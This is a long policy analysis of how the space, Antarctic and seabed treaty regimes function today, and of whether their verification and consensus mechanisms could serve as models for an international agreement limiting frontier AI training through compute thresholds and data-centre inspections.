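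The ITU sets deadlines to stop governments from reserving frequencies they do not use. For most large constellations, the operator must put a first satellite into service within seven years of filing. It must then deploy 10 percent of the constellation within two years, half within five and all of it within seven. If China kept its full plan, it would need about 20,000 satellites in orbit by the end of 2034, 100,000 by 2037 and 200,000 by 2039. If an operator misses a target, the ITU can reduce the size of the network it recognises.

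These rules have a force that Article IX lacks, because an operator that ignores them risks losing protection from interference. But they deal with radio signals rather than collisions. The ITU does not check whether an orbit is too crowded or an operator can remove its dead satellites. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, considers it politically impossible to give the ITU wider powers.

### Debris guidelines and the five-year rule

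In 2002 the main space agencies agreed on guidelines to limit debris. Under these, operators should use up or release leftover fuel so that it cannot explode, avoid deliberate break-ups and remove satellites from low orbit within 25 years of the end of their mission. The United Nations adopted its own debris guidelines in 2007 and wider guidelines on sustainability in 2019. None of these is binding under international law, although governments can make them conditions of a national licence.

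In 2022 the FCC shortened the limit to five years for the satellites it licenses, including foreign ones whose operators seek access to the American market. ESA adopted the same limit for its own missions in 2023. These rules can apply to many operators without a treaty, but other regulators do not have to adopt them.

Compliance has improved. ESA found that 86 to 99 percent of satellites under 1,000 kilograms that had finished their missions in low orbit since 2020 were low enough to fall within 25 years without further action. Only 57 percent of heavier satellites were. The share of rocket stages that operators brought down under control rose from 10 to over 65 percent in a decade. ESA still thinks that compliance is too low and that even meeting the usual target of 90 percent successful disposal will not reduce the amount of debris.

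Part of the improvement comes from constellations whose operators chose low orbits for their own reasons, so it is weak evidence that operators follow the guidelines when doing so is expensive. Officials from several space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the costs and benefits of following the 2019 guidelines rather than treating them as a legal duty.

### Pledges against tests and Russia's veto

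In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 35 countries later made the same pledge. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make this pledge, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Of the four countries that had carried out such tests since 2007, the United States voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Critics objected that the resolution did not stop countries from keeping the missiles they had already tested or developing other weapons against satellites.

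The resolution is not binding, but there is no public evidence of another destructive missile test up to the end of 2025. The pledge is easier to verify than a general ban on space weapons, because other countries can see the debris from a test. The United States also gives up little by making the pledge, because it already knows that its missile works.

American officials said in February 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied. In April the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban in Article IV and urge states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that it should cover all weapons in space. In May a Russian draft that covered all of them failed, with seven votes for and seven against.

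The treaty does not forbid developing such a weapon on the ground, so the United States was not accusing Russia of breaking it. The veto stopped states from strengthening the rule but left the existing ban in force.

### A conference of the parties

Sandler proposes that the Outer Space Treaty's members meet regularly in a conference of the parties, as the members of many environmental treaties do. He thinks the lack of such meetings helps explain why the treaty's rules have barely changed since 1967.

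His plan relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which later agreements between the parties help determine what a treaty means. For example, Article IX requires "due regard" for the interests of other states, and the conference could agree that this includes removing dead satellites and reporting break-ups. Parts of the voluntary 2019 guidelines would then become an authoritative interpretation of a binding rule, and governments would not have to ratify each decision. In 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate treaty's conference can count as such agreements.

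The UN's existing space committee could in principle do the same work, but Sandler points out that its resolutions are only recommendations and its membership differs from the treaty's. He suggests that the conference begin with subjects on which states already agree to some extent: traffic, supervision of companies, liability and the reporting of space activities. Mining, weapons and safety zones on the Moon could come later.

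States would have to amend the treaty to create the conference. A majority of 60 of the 118 parties could set it up, but China, Russia or the United States could reject the amendment and stay out. The states that joined would decide by consensus, so any of them could block a decision. Sandler acknowledges this danger and cites the climate conferences, where a few states have repeatedly weakened or blocked agreements.

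Another weakness of his draft is that it allows the conference to adopt "technical standards or best-practice guidelines" but denies it any power to "amend or add to the rights and obligations" of states. This limit might reassure governments that worry about losing control, but a state that disliked a debris rule could argue that the rule was a new obligation and so beyond the conference's powers. The conference would be most useful for recording agreements that the main space powers already wanted to make binding.

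### Whether the treaty still works

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that Cold War space institutions "no longer effectively serve their intended functions". They say that the treaty depends on goodwill and has no effective way to enforce its rules or settle disputes, and that its drafters did not anticipate today's private space industry. They also think the United States is giving up some of its responsibility to supervise its companies. Even so, they call the treaty "our best option to date".

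The Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on crowding in orbit and provides no way to set one, and its duty to consult has not stopped any weapon tests. States have dealt with debris, crowding and weapon tests mostly through voluntary guidelines, national licences and radio rules.

The treaty's two clearest bans have lasted much better. There is no public evidence that any state has put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Barentine and Venkatesan suggest that the major powers might already be doing so, but they call this "speculative at best". Nobody can rule it out, because the treaty gives states no right to inspect satellites. The ban also may not have restrained anyone, since neither superpower thought such weapons very useful in the 1960s. The alleged Russian programme may be a harder test, because its weapon would be meant to destroy satellites rather than cities.

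No state has claimed the Moon or any other celestial body. The closest anyone came to a territorial claim in space was in 1976, when eight equatorial countries declared that the parts of the geostationary orbit above them were their territory. They argued that this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, was not part of outer space, which the treaty does not define. Other states rejected the claim, and satellites continued to use the orbit without the eight countries' permission.

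A state or company can still gain some of the benefits of ownership without claiming it. Barentine and Venkatesan expect the first countries to reach the best sites on the Moon to keep them in practice, because later arrivals must not interfere with their work. A large constellation can also make an orbit too crowded for others to use safely. States have never agreed how much use amounts to the appropriation that Article II bans.

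Barentine and Venkatesan want states to legally recognise space as an environment and to make licences conditional on environmental impact. National regulators could start setting such conditions without a new treaty, as the FCC did with its five-year rule. A worldwide rule would need the support of the same governments that have so far kept their debris guidelines voluntary.

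## How the Antarctic and seabed regimes work today

The Outer Space Treaty has no regular meeting at which its members could agree on limits to debris or crowding. The Antarctic Treaty and the International Seabed Authority do have such meetings, but both decide important questions by consensus, so any one voting member can block a decision. In Antarctica, this rule has protected the original bans and prevented many new ones. On the seabed, it has helped keep the Authority from finishing its mining rules, and a company that wants to mine has turned to the United States instead.

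### Inspections and military activity in Antarctica

Inspections began in 1963, and governments have since carried out roughly sixty. No team is known to have reported a breach of the ban on military activity. Since the Madrid Protocol took effect in 1998, inspectors have also checked how stations treat the environment. They have found poorly protected fuel tanks, abandoned buildings and old waste.

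The inspection record is reassuring but incomplete. Inspectors go mainly to coasts that ships can reach, so stations deep inland get few visits. An inspector can see a satellite dish but may not know who uses its data, since the same ground station can serve weather forecasters and an air force.

The treaty also survived the 1982 war between two of its members, Britain and Argentina, over the Falkland Islands. Both kept the fighting out of the treaty area. British forces ended the war by retaking Southern Thule, an island about 60 kilometres north of the treaty's boundary at 60° South.

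The Antarctic Treaty grew from twelve member states to 58 by 2025, and 29 of them had a vote. Malaysia, which led the campaign against the treaty at the United Nations in the 1980s, joined in 2011.

### What one member can block

The parties find it harder to add new rules than to keep old ones. In 2022 most of them wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species because it breeds on sea ice that is likely to shrink. China objected that the evidence of decline was insufficient, and the proposal failed. Other governments could still protect the penguins from their own citizens' activities.

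The dispute over new voting members follows political alliances more closely. No country has gained a vote since the Czech Republic in 2014. Canada and Belarus applied, but neither won consensus in 2024. The parties planned to hold their 2026 meeting in Hiroshima in May.

A separate commission, which also works by consensus, manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. In 2016 it created a reserve of 1.55 million square kilometres in the Ross Sea, after China and then Russia dropped their objections. The two countries have since opposed further large reserves, and the commission created none at its annual meetings up to 2025.

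The commission allows ships to catch 620,000 tonnes of krill a year in the southwest Atlantic. It also used to limit the catch near the Antarctic Peninsula, where penguins, seals and whales feed, to 25 percent of that total, or 155,000 tonnes. That limit expired in 2024 when members failed to renew it, so ships could concentrate their fishing near the peninsula. In 2025 the fleet reached the overall limit for the first time, and the fishery closed early.

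### Russian surveys and the belief that the mining ban ends in 2048

In 2020 the Russian state company Rosgeo said its ship had surveyed the Antarctic seabed with seismic equipment, which uses sound waves to map rock layers. It estimated that the continent's offshore basins could hold about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas. Newspapers reported in May 2024 that Russia had found 511 billion barrels of oil, which is 70 billion tonnes converted at 7.3 barrels a tonne. But the figure is an estimate, and nobody has drilled an oil well to check it.

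Russia says that the surveys are scientific, and the British government told parliament in 2024 that it had received assurances of this. The Madrid Protocol allows research but does not define the difference between research and prospecting. Publishing the results is one useful sign of research, because the Antarctic Treaty requires parties to share scientific findings as far as feasible, while a prospector has reason to keep its findings secret. The minerals convention that states abandoned in 1989 would have defined prospecting and required notice of it.

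Reports about the surveys often say that the mining ban expires in 2048. It does not. From January of that year any consultative party can call a review conference, but the ban would still last until binding mining rules replaced it, and any change would need two approvals:

- A majority of all parties must adopt it, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
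- Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify it, including all 26 of the original group. Russia, China, the United States, Australia and France are all in that group, and each could stop the change.

A dissatisfied state has one way to leave the protocol. If a conference adopts a change to the ban and the change has not taken effect within three years, any party can give two years' notice and withdraw. A state could therefore leave in about 2053 at the earliest, and only if most of the others had already voted for a change.

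### Why the seabed has rules for exploration but not for mining

The Authority issued exploration rules for nodules in 2000, for the sulphides around hot vents in 2010 and for the metal-rich crusts on undersea mountains in 2012. These were easier to agree on than mining rules because several governments had invested in sites before the Authority existed and wanted secure rights to them. Exploration also produces no revenue to share and disturbs far less of the seabed than mining would.

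Rules for exploitation, meaning commercial mining, have to settle how much companies pay, how much damage they may do and who checks compliance. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that delegates were working on the third version of a consolidated text in July. They made progress on test mining and preventing monopolies, but still disagreed about how to price environmental damage and what rights nearby coastal states should have.

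The Authority may also have little money to share. It must compensate developing countries whose mines on land lose business to seabed mining. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited a consultants' report that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. The group said the Authority could not cover these losses and still have a surplus to distribute. If that is right, seabed mining could leave some developing countries worse off, although the common heritage principle was meant to help them.

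The delay in writing mining rules has begun to cause further delay. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, found that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than they had planned, which the contractors blamed on the lack of rules. But their surveys are a main source of the environmental data that the Authority needs to write those rules.

### The two-year rule

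In June 2021 Nauru tried to force the Authority to finish its mining rules by invoking a clause in the 1994 agreement that lets a state demand them within two years. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Authority missed the deadline of 9 July 2023, and its Council then missed its 2025 target for adopting the rules.

Once the deadline has passed, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" an application even if the mining rules are unfinished. Governments disagree about whether the Council may still refuse one. The question matters because the voting rules make it harder to reject an application than to block the mining rules. The Council can adopt mining rules only by consensus, so any of its 36 members can stop them. Rejecting an application that the commission recommends requires two-thirds of those voting, which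 is 24 if all members vote, and a majority in every chamber.

According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause by the end of the July 2026 session. Any one of them with a seat on the Council can delay the rules by withholding its consent. China and Nauru are among the members that want the Authority to move faster.

The members could not even agree to review how the system was working. The law of the sea convention requires a review every five years, but the last was a decade ago. Most members who spoke in July wanted a new one, while China, Japan, India and Russia said it would distract from the mining rules. The Assembly put off the decision until 2027.

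### The American route

The Metals Company had planned to apply to the Authority through Nauru in June 2025, but in March it announced that its American subsidiary would instead apply for a United States permit under the 1980 act. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, and the company applied within days.

On 21 January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) finalised a rule that merges the reviews for exploration and mining. Companies previously went through the two steps separately, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). The Metals Company then submitted a combined application and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. It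 has a second application for exploration alone. Both areas are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

| | USA-A | USA-B |
|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | Exploration licence and mining permit | Exploration licence |
| Area | About 65,000 km² | About 122,000 km² |
| Certification | Decision expected by mid-December 2026 | May 2026 |
| Environmental review | Draft to follow certification | In preparation |
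| Final decision | Company hopes for the permit by November 2027 | After the review |

In December, NOAA is expected to decide only whether to certify The Metals Company's application, according to the company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). Certification means the company has the money and technical ability to carry out its plan, and the plan meets the law's requirements. NOAA must then publish an environmental review and take comments before it can issue a permit. A Reuters report, carried as Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), instead described the December decision as one on the licence and permit. No decision on certification had been reported by 4 December.

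In spring the company expected the whole process to end by March 2027, but it now hopes to have the permit by November 2027. It had about $123 million available at the end of September and used $19.4 million in its operations that quarter. At that rate, the money would last about six quarters. The company therefore has good reason to present each procedural step to investors as a success.

On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application, which must be USA-B because NOAA has certified no other. The groups argue that NOAA broke the 1980 act by failing to release studies of the likely effects and evidence that the company qualified, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs. The case concerns American procedure,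 so a victory for the groups could delay the licence without deciding whether the United States may issue it under international law.

### Leases in American waters

Trump's order also covers the seabed near American coasts. A coastal state has the sole right to the minerals of its own continental shelf, so the United States does not need the Authority's permission to mine there. The Interior Department sells leases for this seabed, while NOAA handles permits for international waters.

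On 19 November 2026 Wetstone, a New York company, bid $6 million for two areas off American Samoa that cover 31 million acres, or about 125,000 square kilometres. The leases allow only surveys and exploration for now, and mining would need further approval, although the headline of Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) uses the term "mining leases".

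A federal judge had already found the environmental assessment for that sale unlawful because it ignored the mining that might follow. On 25 November she ruled the same way on a sale of up to 69 million acres near Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands, according to Samoa News' *Judge rules Marianas seabed mining lease assessment violates Endangered Species Act*. She did not cancel the sale, which officials had set for 16 December.

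### The orders of July 2026

The Metals Company still has contracts with the Authority through two subsidiaries, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining. In January 2026 the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, wrote to all 21 contractors to ask about anything that might put them in breach of their obligations, which include accepting the Authority's control over mining in the Area. All the contractors replied that they had nothing to report, but two added that the inquiry was unlawful.

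At the end of May the two subsidiaries asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry while it heard their cases against the Authority. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to explain to the subsidiaries the procedure that had led to the inquiry. It also told both sides to cooperate and avoid making the dispute worse. These measures are temporary and do not decide whether the companies broke their contracts. The Council's decision later that month still referred to "contractors under the inquiry", so the inquiry had apparently not ended.

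During the same session the Council extended NORI's exploration contract. Many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from compliance, and Brazil said that approving it implied no judgment on whether NORI had complied. Greenpeace objected that the American application drew on data the subsidiaries had gathered under the Authority's contracts. The company is relying on the international system to protect its sites from other contractors while it asks the United States for permission to mine.

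### Whose permission a miner needs

The United States argues that it can license its citizens to mine the deep seabed because such mining is a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). It attended the July session as a non-member and said there that it had so far only received applications, and that publishing them did not mean it would approve them.

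When the company announced its plan, Carvalho replied that any unilateral mining "would constitute a violation of international law". The members also reaffirmed that only the Authority can regulate mining in the Area.

Because the United States is outside the convention, the argument depends largely on customary law. Supporters of the Authority can point to its near-universal membership and to the American vote for the common heritage principle in 1970. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), notes that the United States treats the convention as a statement of customary law. But a custom generally does not bind a state that objected consistently while the custom was forming, and the United States can answer that it rejected the mining terms in 1982 and never ratified the 1994 agreement that revised them. It did sign that agreement, though, which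 makes its objection look less consistent.

Even if no state may appropriate the seabed, a state outside the convention does not necessarily have to apply to the Authority. The 1980 act disclaims sovereignty, so the United States can argue that it is regulating its own companies and claiming no territory. But a permit to take minerals from a particular site looks much like a right over those minerals, and Article 137 of the convention also forbids states to claim such rights.

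Carvalho suggested asking the Chamber for an opinion on whether the ban on appropriation is customary law, and on how members should treat foreign claims and the minerals recovered under them. Many governments liked the idea but thought the questions were poorly prepared, and the Assembly postponed the matter. The question about minerals could have the most practical effect. The Metals Company may have to send its first nodules to a plant in Japan because its planned American refinery might not be ready. Japan is a party to the convention, which requires members not to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules. If Japan and other members refused to handle the nodules, an American permit would be worth much less.

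The applications already affect other countries' interests. Companies have applied outside the system for areas that overlap by about 80,000 square kilometres with sites reserved for the Enterprise, the Authority's mining arm. By October the areas sought under American law were comparable in size to those the Authority had licensed, according to Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026).

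### Deadlock, absence and unfinished rules

The effect of a consensus rule depends on what remains in force when members disagree. In Antarctica the mining ban continues through any deadlock, whereas the krill rule lapsed because it had an expiry date. Without a mining code, a company working through the Authority has no settled terms for mining. That suits governments that want a pause, but it also made the American route more attractive to The Metals Company. The 1994 negotiators foresaw a deadlock and wrote the two-year rule to break it, but they did not make clear what the Council had to do after the deadline.

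American absence from the Authority matters more now than it did when nobody was ready to mine. The United States gave up a vote that could have helped it press for workable rules, and the Authority lost direct control over companies that can use American law. The members still hope that the United States will join. In July they elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that Italy would give its seat to the United States if it joined. In Antarctica, by contrast, the major powers are all parties to the protocol. Russia therefore defends its surveys as research that the mining ban allows, and has not claimed a right to mine.

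The Antarctic ban was complete when it took effect, while members of the seabed regime still had to design its promised licensing system. Postponing the details avoided a repeat of the poor forecasts of 1982, but by the time the Authority worked on those details, companies had investors to satisfy and a large group of governments opposed mining altogether.

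## Why treaties for physical commons may not transfer to AI

The Antarctic Treaty applies south of 60° South, and the seabed regime applies beyond national jurisdiction. AI has no comparable boundary, because companies develop it inside states and people use the same systems for thousands of purposes. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have already managed. Whether such precedents support an AI treaty depends on how closely they resemble the case of AI.

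### When a comparison counts as evidence

An analogy supports a prediction only if the features that made the first case succeed are also present in the second. In Antarctica, one such feature is that an inspector can see a military base.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many use the comparison in ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Some writers use deterrence theory to analyse rivalry over AI, some learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and others point out that governments once took radical proposals seriously. These uses are reasonable, but none shows that a similar treaty would work for AI. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample overrepresents writers who found the comparison useful. Nuclear history is also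 a single case, which makes it hard to tell which of its features were essential.

A more careful method is to compare one feature at a time. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* does this for 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification tools. The table does the same for the main properties of the older regimes. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models at any given time.

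| Property | Antarctica and space when states signed | Civil atomic energy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Outside accepted jurisdiction, except for the Antarctic claims | Inside states | Inside states |
| Main operators | Governments | Governments and licensed companies | Private companies |
| Forbidden act | Military bases, new claims, nuclear weapons in orbit | Diverting material to weapons | Not agreed |
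| Theft | Not relevant | Leaves less material behind | Leaves the original in place |
| Visibility | High in Antarctica, low inside satellites | High at declared plants, low at secret ones | High for large data centres, low for small ones |
| Pace of change | Years | Decades | Months |
| States needed at the start | Twelve for Antarctica, two above all for space | Main suppliers | United States and China, then chip suppliers |

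### Data centres are on national territory

The Antarctic Treaty allowed inspections of the superpowers' polar stations but not of their home territory. An AI treaty would have to cover data centres on home territory, in places such as Texas and Inner Mongolia. Even the orbital data centres that SpaceX wants to launch would remain under the jurisdiction of the state that registered them.

Atomic energy is therefore a closer comparison than Antarctica or space. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson respond to critics of the nuclear model that computation is physical too, since it takes equipment, space and energy. They add that American export controls on advanced chips already resemble the controls on some nuclear equipment. They most want to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency's mixture of independence and technical skill, which allowed its director general to contradict the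 United States over Iraq in 2003.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive inspection only of states without nuclear weapons. With AI, other countries would most want to inspect the two leading states, the United States and China. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security agreements, including the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which is a better precedent for inspecting leading powers. Under START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's sites at short notice. At certain facilities they stayed around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

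Rivals can accept intrusive inspections on their own territory, but they can also end them. Russia halted inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine.

### Where the forbidden act begins

Dangerous AI development is harder to recognise than a military base. A developer can use the same chips and much the same methods to train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and may not know which it is until after training.

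In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses of atomic energy. Her account contradicts critics of the nuclear analogy, who often say the line was clear. States had to negotiate it, and they adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Iran's uranium, enriched to 60 percent, is an example of material in the disputed area between peaceful and dangerous uses.

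States could negotiate a limit on AI training, but it would be harder to justify than a limit on plutonium. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. With an agreed number, states would at least know what they had to do. But a government that thought the number too strict would have more reason to cheat than one that believed exceeding it even slightly would cause a disaster.

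### Stolen models leave no gap in the accounts

Nuclear accounting can reveal a theft because material can be in only one place. If a thief copies a model's weights, the owner still has them, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. A state that had trained a dangerous model could delete it but probably could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. Barnett concludes that preventing the training would be much easier than containing the trained model.

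Chips, unlike models, can be counted much as uranium can, so many proposals focus on compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Hatz reports that the comparison with uranium is limited because chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and because there is no nuclear equivalent of publishing a finished model.

### What inspectors could see

Large data centres are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that governments use satellite and infrared images and equipment suppliers' records to look for undeclared ones, then inspect suspicious sites. It also recommends checking a facility's design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear plants.

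Large sites are much easier to find than small ones because they use far more power. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. Sixteen chips need about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten electric kettles.

The concentration of AI hardware also makes it easier to monitor. According to Barnett, a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and most existing computing power is in relatively few large data centres. He thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Smugglers leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to open military data centres.

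Even after finding the chips, inspectors would need to know what they were doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, or groups of connected chips. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could check randomly chosen racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. If an operator had tampered with 5 percent of the racks, the chance of catching it would be:

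*1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of racks inspected*

Monitoring twenty racks would give a 64 percent chance of detecting forbidden work, and monitoring sixty would give 95 percent. These odds hold only if the monitoring equipment can recognise such work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers verification of many agreements "likely feasible" with enough political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. But it lists as a core difficulty classifying what chips are doing when their owner wants to deceive inspectors.

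Wasil and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and that defectors, rather than the treaty's members, exposed the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method partly to protect proprietary information, a concern AI companies would share.

### How a compute threshold would work

A compute threshold limits the total number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty based on one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Barnett, and want governments to stop anyone building AI much more intelligent than humans until they know how to do it safely. Their plan has five main steps:

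1. Governments find existing chips through sales records, power use, informants and inspections, and track new ones from the factory.
2. They move every large cluster into a monitored data centre. The limit elsewhere is the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Developers may train freely up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they need approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ the treaty bans training.
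4. Inspectors check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. They have constant physical access at first, until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices.
5. A council led by the United States and China runs the agreement and can change the limits. Members put pressure on other countries through sanctions and export controls, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

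A simple calculation shows how the limits fit together. Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is generous. The time that 16 of them need is:

*time = total operations ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ operations a second)*

One unmonitored cluster would take about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not easily use it to break the ban. But it would reach 10²² operations, the level at which training is supposed to need approval, in about a week, so inspectors who check only the large data centres would miss some of that training.

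The ban would be strict even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train its R1 model, and that OpenAI used about five times the limit for gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models like these, but nobody could train another with that much computing power. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

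### Why the threshold would weaken

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations today, a hundred times the proposed limit. The time before someone could train it within the limit is:

*years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly improvement)*

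| Yearly improvement | Until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Until 16 chips could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

The council could lower the limit, but that would ban more harmless work, and it would eventually have to monitor very small clusters. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Interviews with researchers would be one way to check compliance. None of the four older regimes has a similar restriction, and the Antarctic Treaty protects freedom of scientific research.

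Open models weaken a threshold further. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so a model with a capability that only one developer has today may be available to download within months. Users can then adapt that model with far less computing power than it took to train.

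Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing legal regime with a compute threshold counts only the operations used in training, not those used to run the model. Barnett responds that dangerous amounts of this computation may need large clusters that inspectors would already be watching. That may be true now, but greater efficiency would weaken this safeguard too.

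These problems strengthen the case for acting early. Barnett judges that governments could reverse a refusal to admit inspectors, but that it would be almost impossible to undo progress in training methods or recall a dangerous model after its release. States could postpone a decision on Antarctic minerals because nobody was about to mine them, whereas delay over AI could leave them unable to control it. But Barnett's ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and he assumes that future models will be dangerous enough to justify the restrictions.

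### How many governments would have to agree

An AI treaty may at first need fewer parties than the seabed treaty did. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and the concentrated chip industry gives a few other governments influence over everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow if the United States and China agree. They think a pact between the two without enforcement elsewhere would last only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

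The number of parties an AI treaty needs would also grow over time. Reaching Antarctica or orbit required ships or rockets, which kept most countries out for decades. The cost of training an AI model of a given ability falls each year, so more countries and companies can train one. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an atomic agency for AI was unlikely because it would be hard to control the technology's spread.

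### The case for the space treaty

In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) argues that the Outer Space Treaty should encourage people who doubt that rivals can agree on AI. The superpowers signed it during the Cold War, when nobody knew how quickly space technology would develop. She considers its limited scope "a feature and not a flaw", because governments laid a foundation without trying to predict every problem.

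Harding accepts that the Outer Space Treaty cannot deal with debris or today's private companies. She says its drafters did not expect companies to be able to explore space, although Article VI came from a dispute over whether companies could operate there at all. Ely Sandler points to a bigger problem in Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue* (2026), saying that the treaty's terms "were never defined" and that states never built on it. The same could happen to a short AI treaty, and sooner, because the technology changes faster.

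The treaty's main bans also covered things that neither superpower much wanted, whereas both leading powers in AI want the most capable systems. Harding's example therefore supports an early agreement on principles, or on uses both governments would gladly give up, more than it supports a limit on development.

### Proposals for an AI agency

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2026, Norway and Finland called on United Nations members to work towards an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together once AI reached certain levels of capability. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the atomic agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Regroup Playbook's *Look to the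 Skies* reports that more than 30 countries backed the declaration, but describes it more cautiously, as a call to explore whether a new institution is needed.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, divides these proposals into seven models, ranging from bodies that build scientific consensus to bodies that enforce restrictions. Støre's comparison does not specify which of the atomic agency's powers the new body would have.

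*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspection. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that AI and nuclear technology are too different. The technical objections apply more to control of models and software than to inspection of chips. Even if inspection worked, the United States and China could each veto sanctions in the Security Council.

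*Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's dual mission of promoting and controlling nuclear technology. According to Hatz, Law and Ho argue against simply copying the agency. Trading help for inspections worked best with countries that lacked uranium or reactors. An AI agency could similarly offer chips or access to models, which might attract countries without a large AI industry. That offer would give the United States and China much less reason to accept inspectors. Sharing the technology could also spread dangerous abilities, as Atoms for Peace did.

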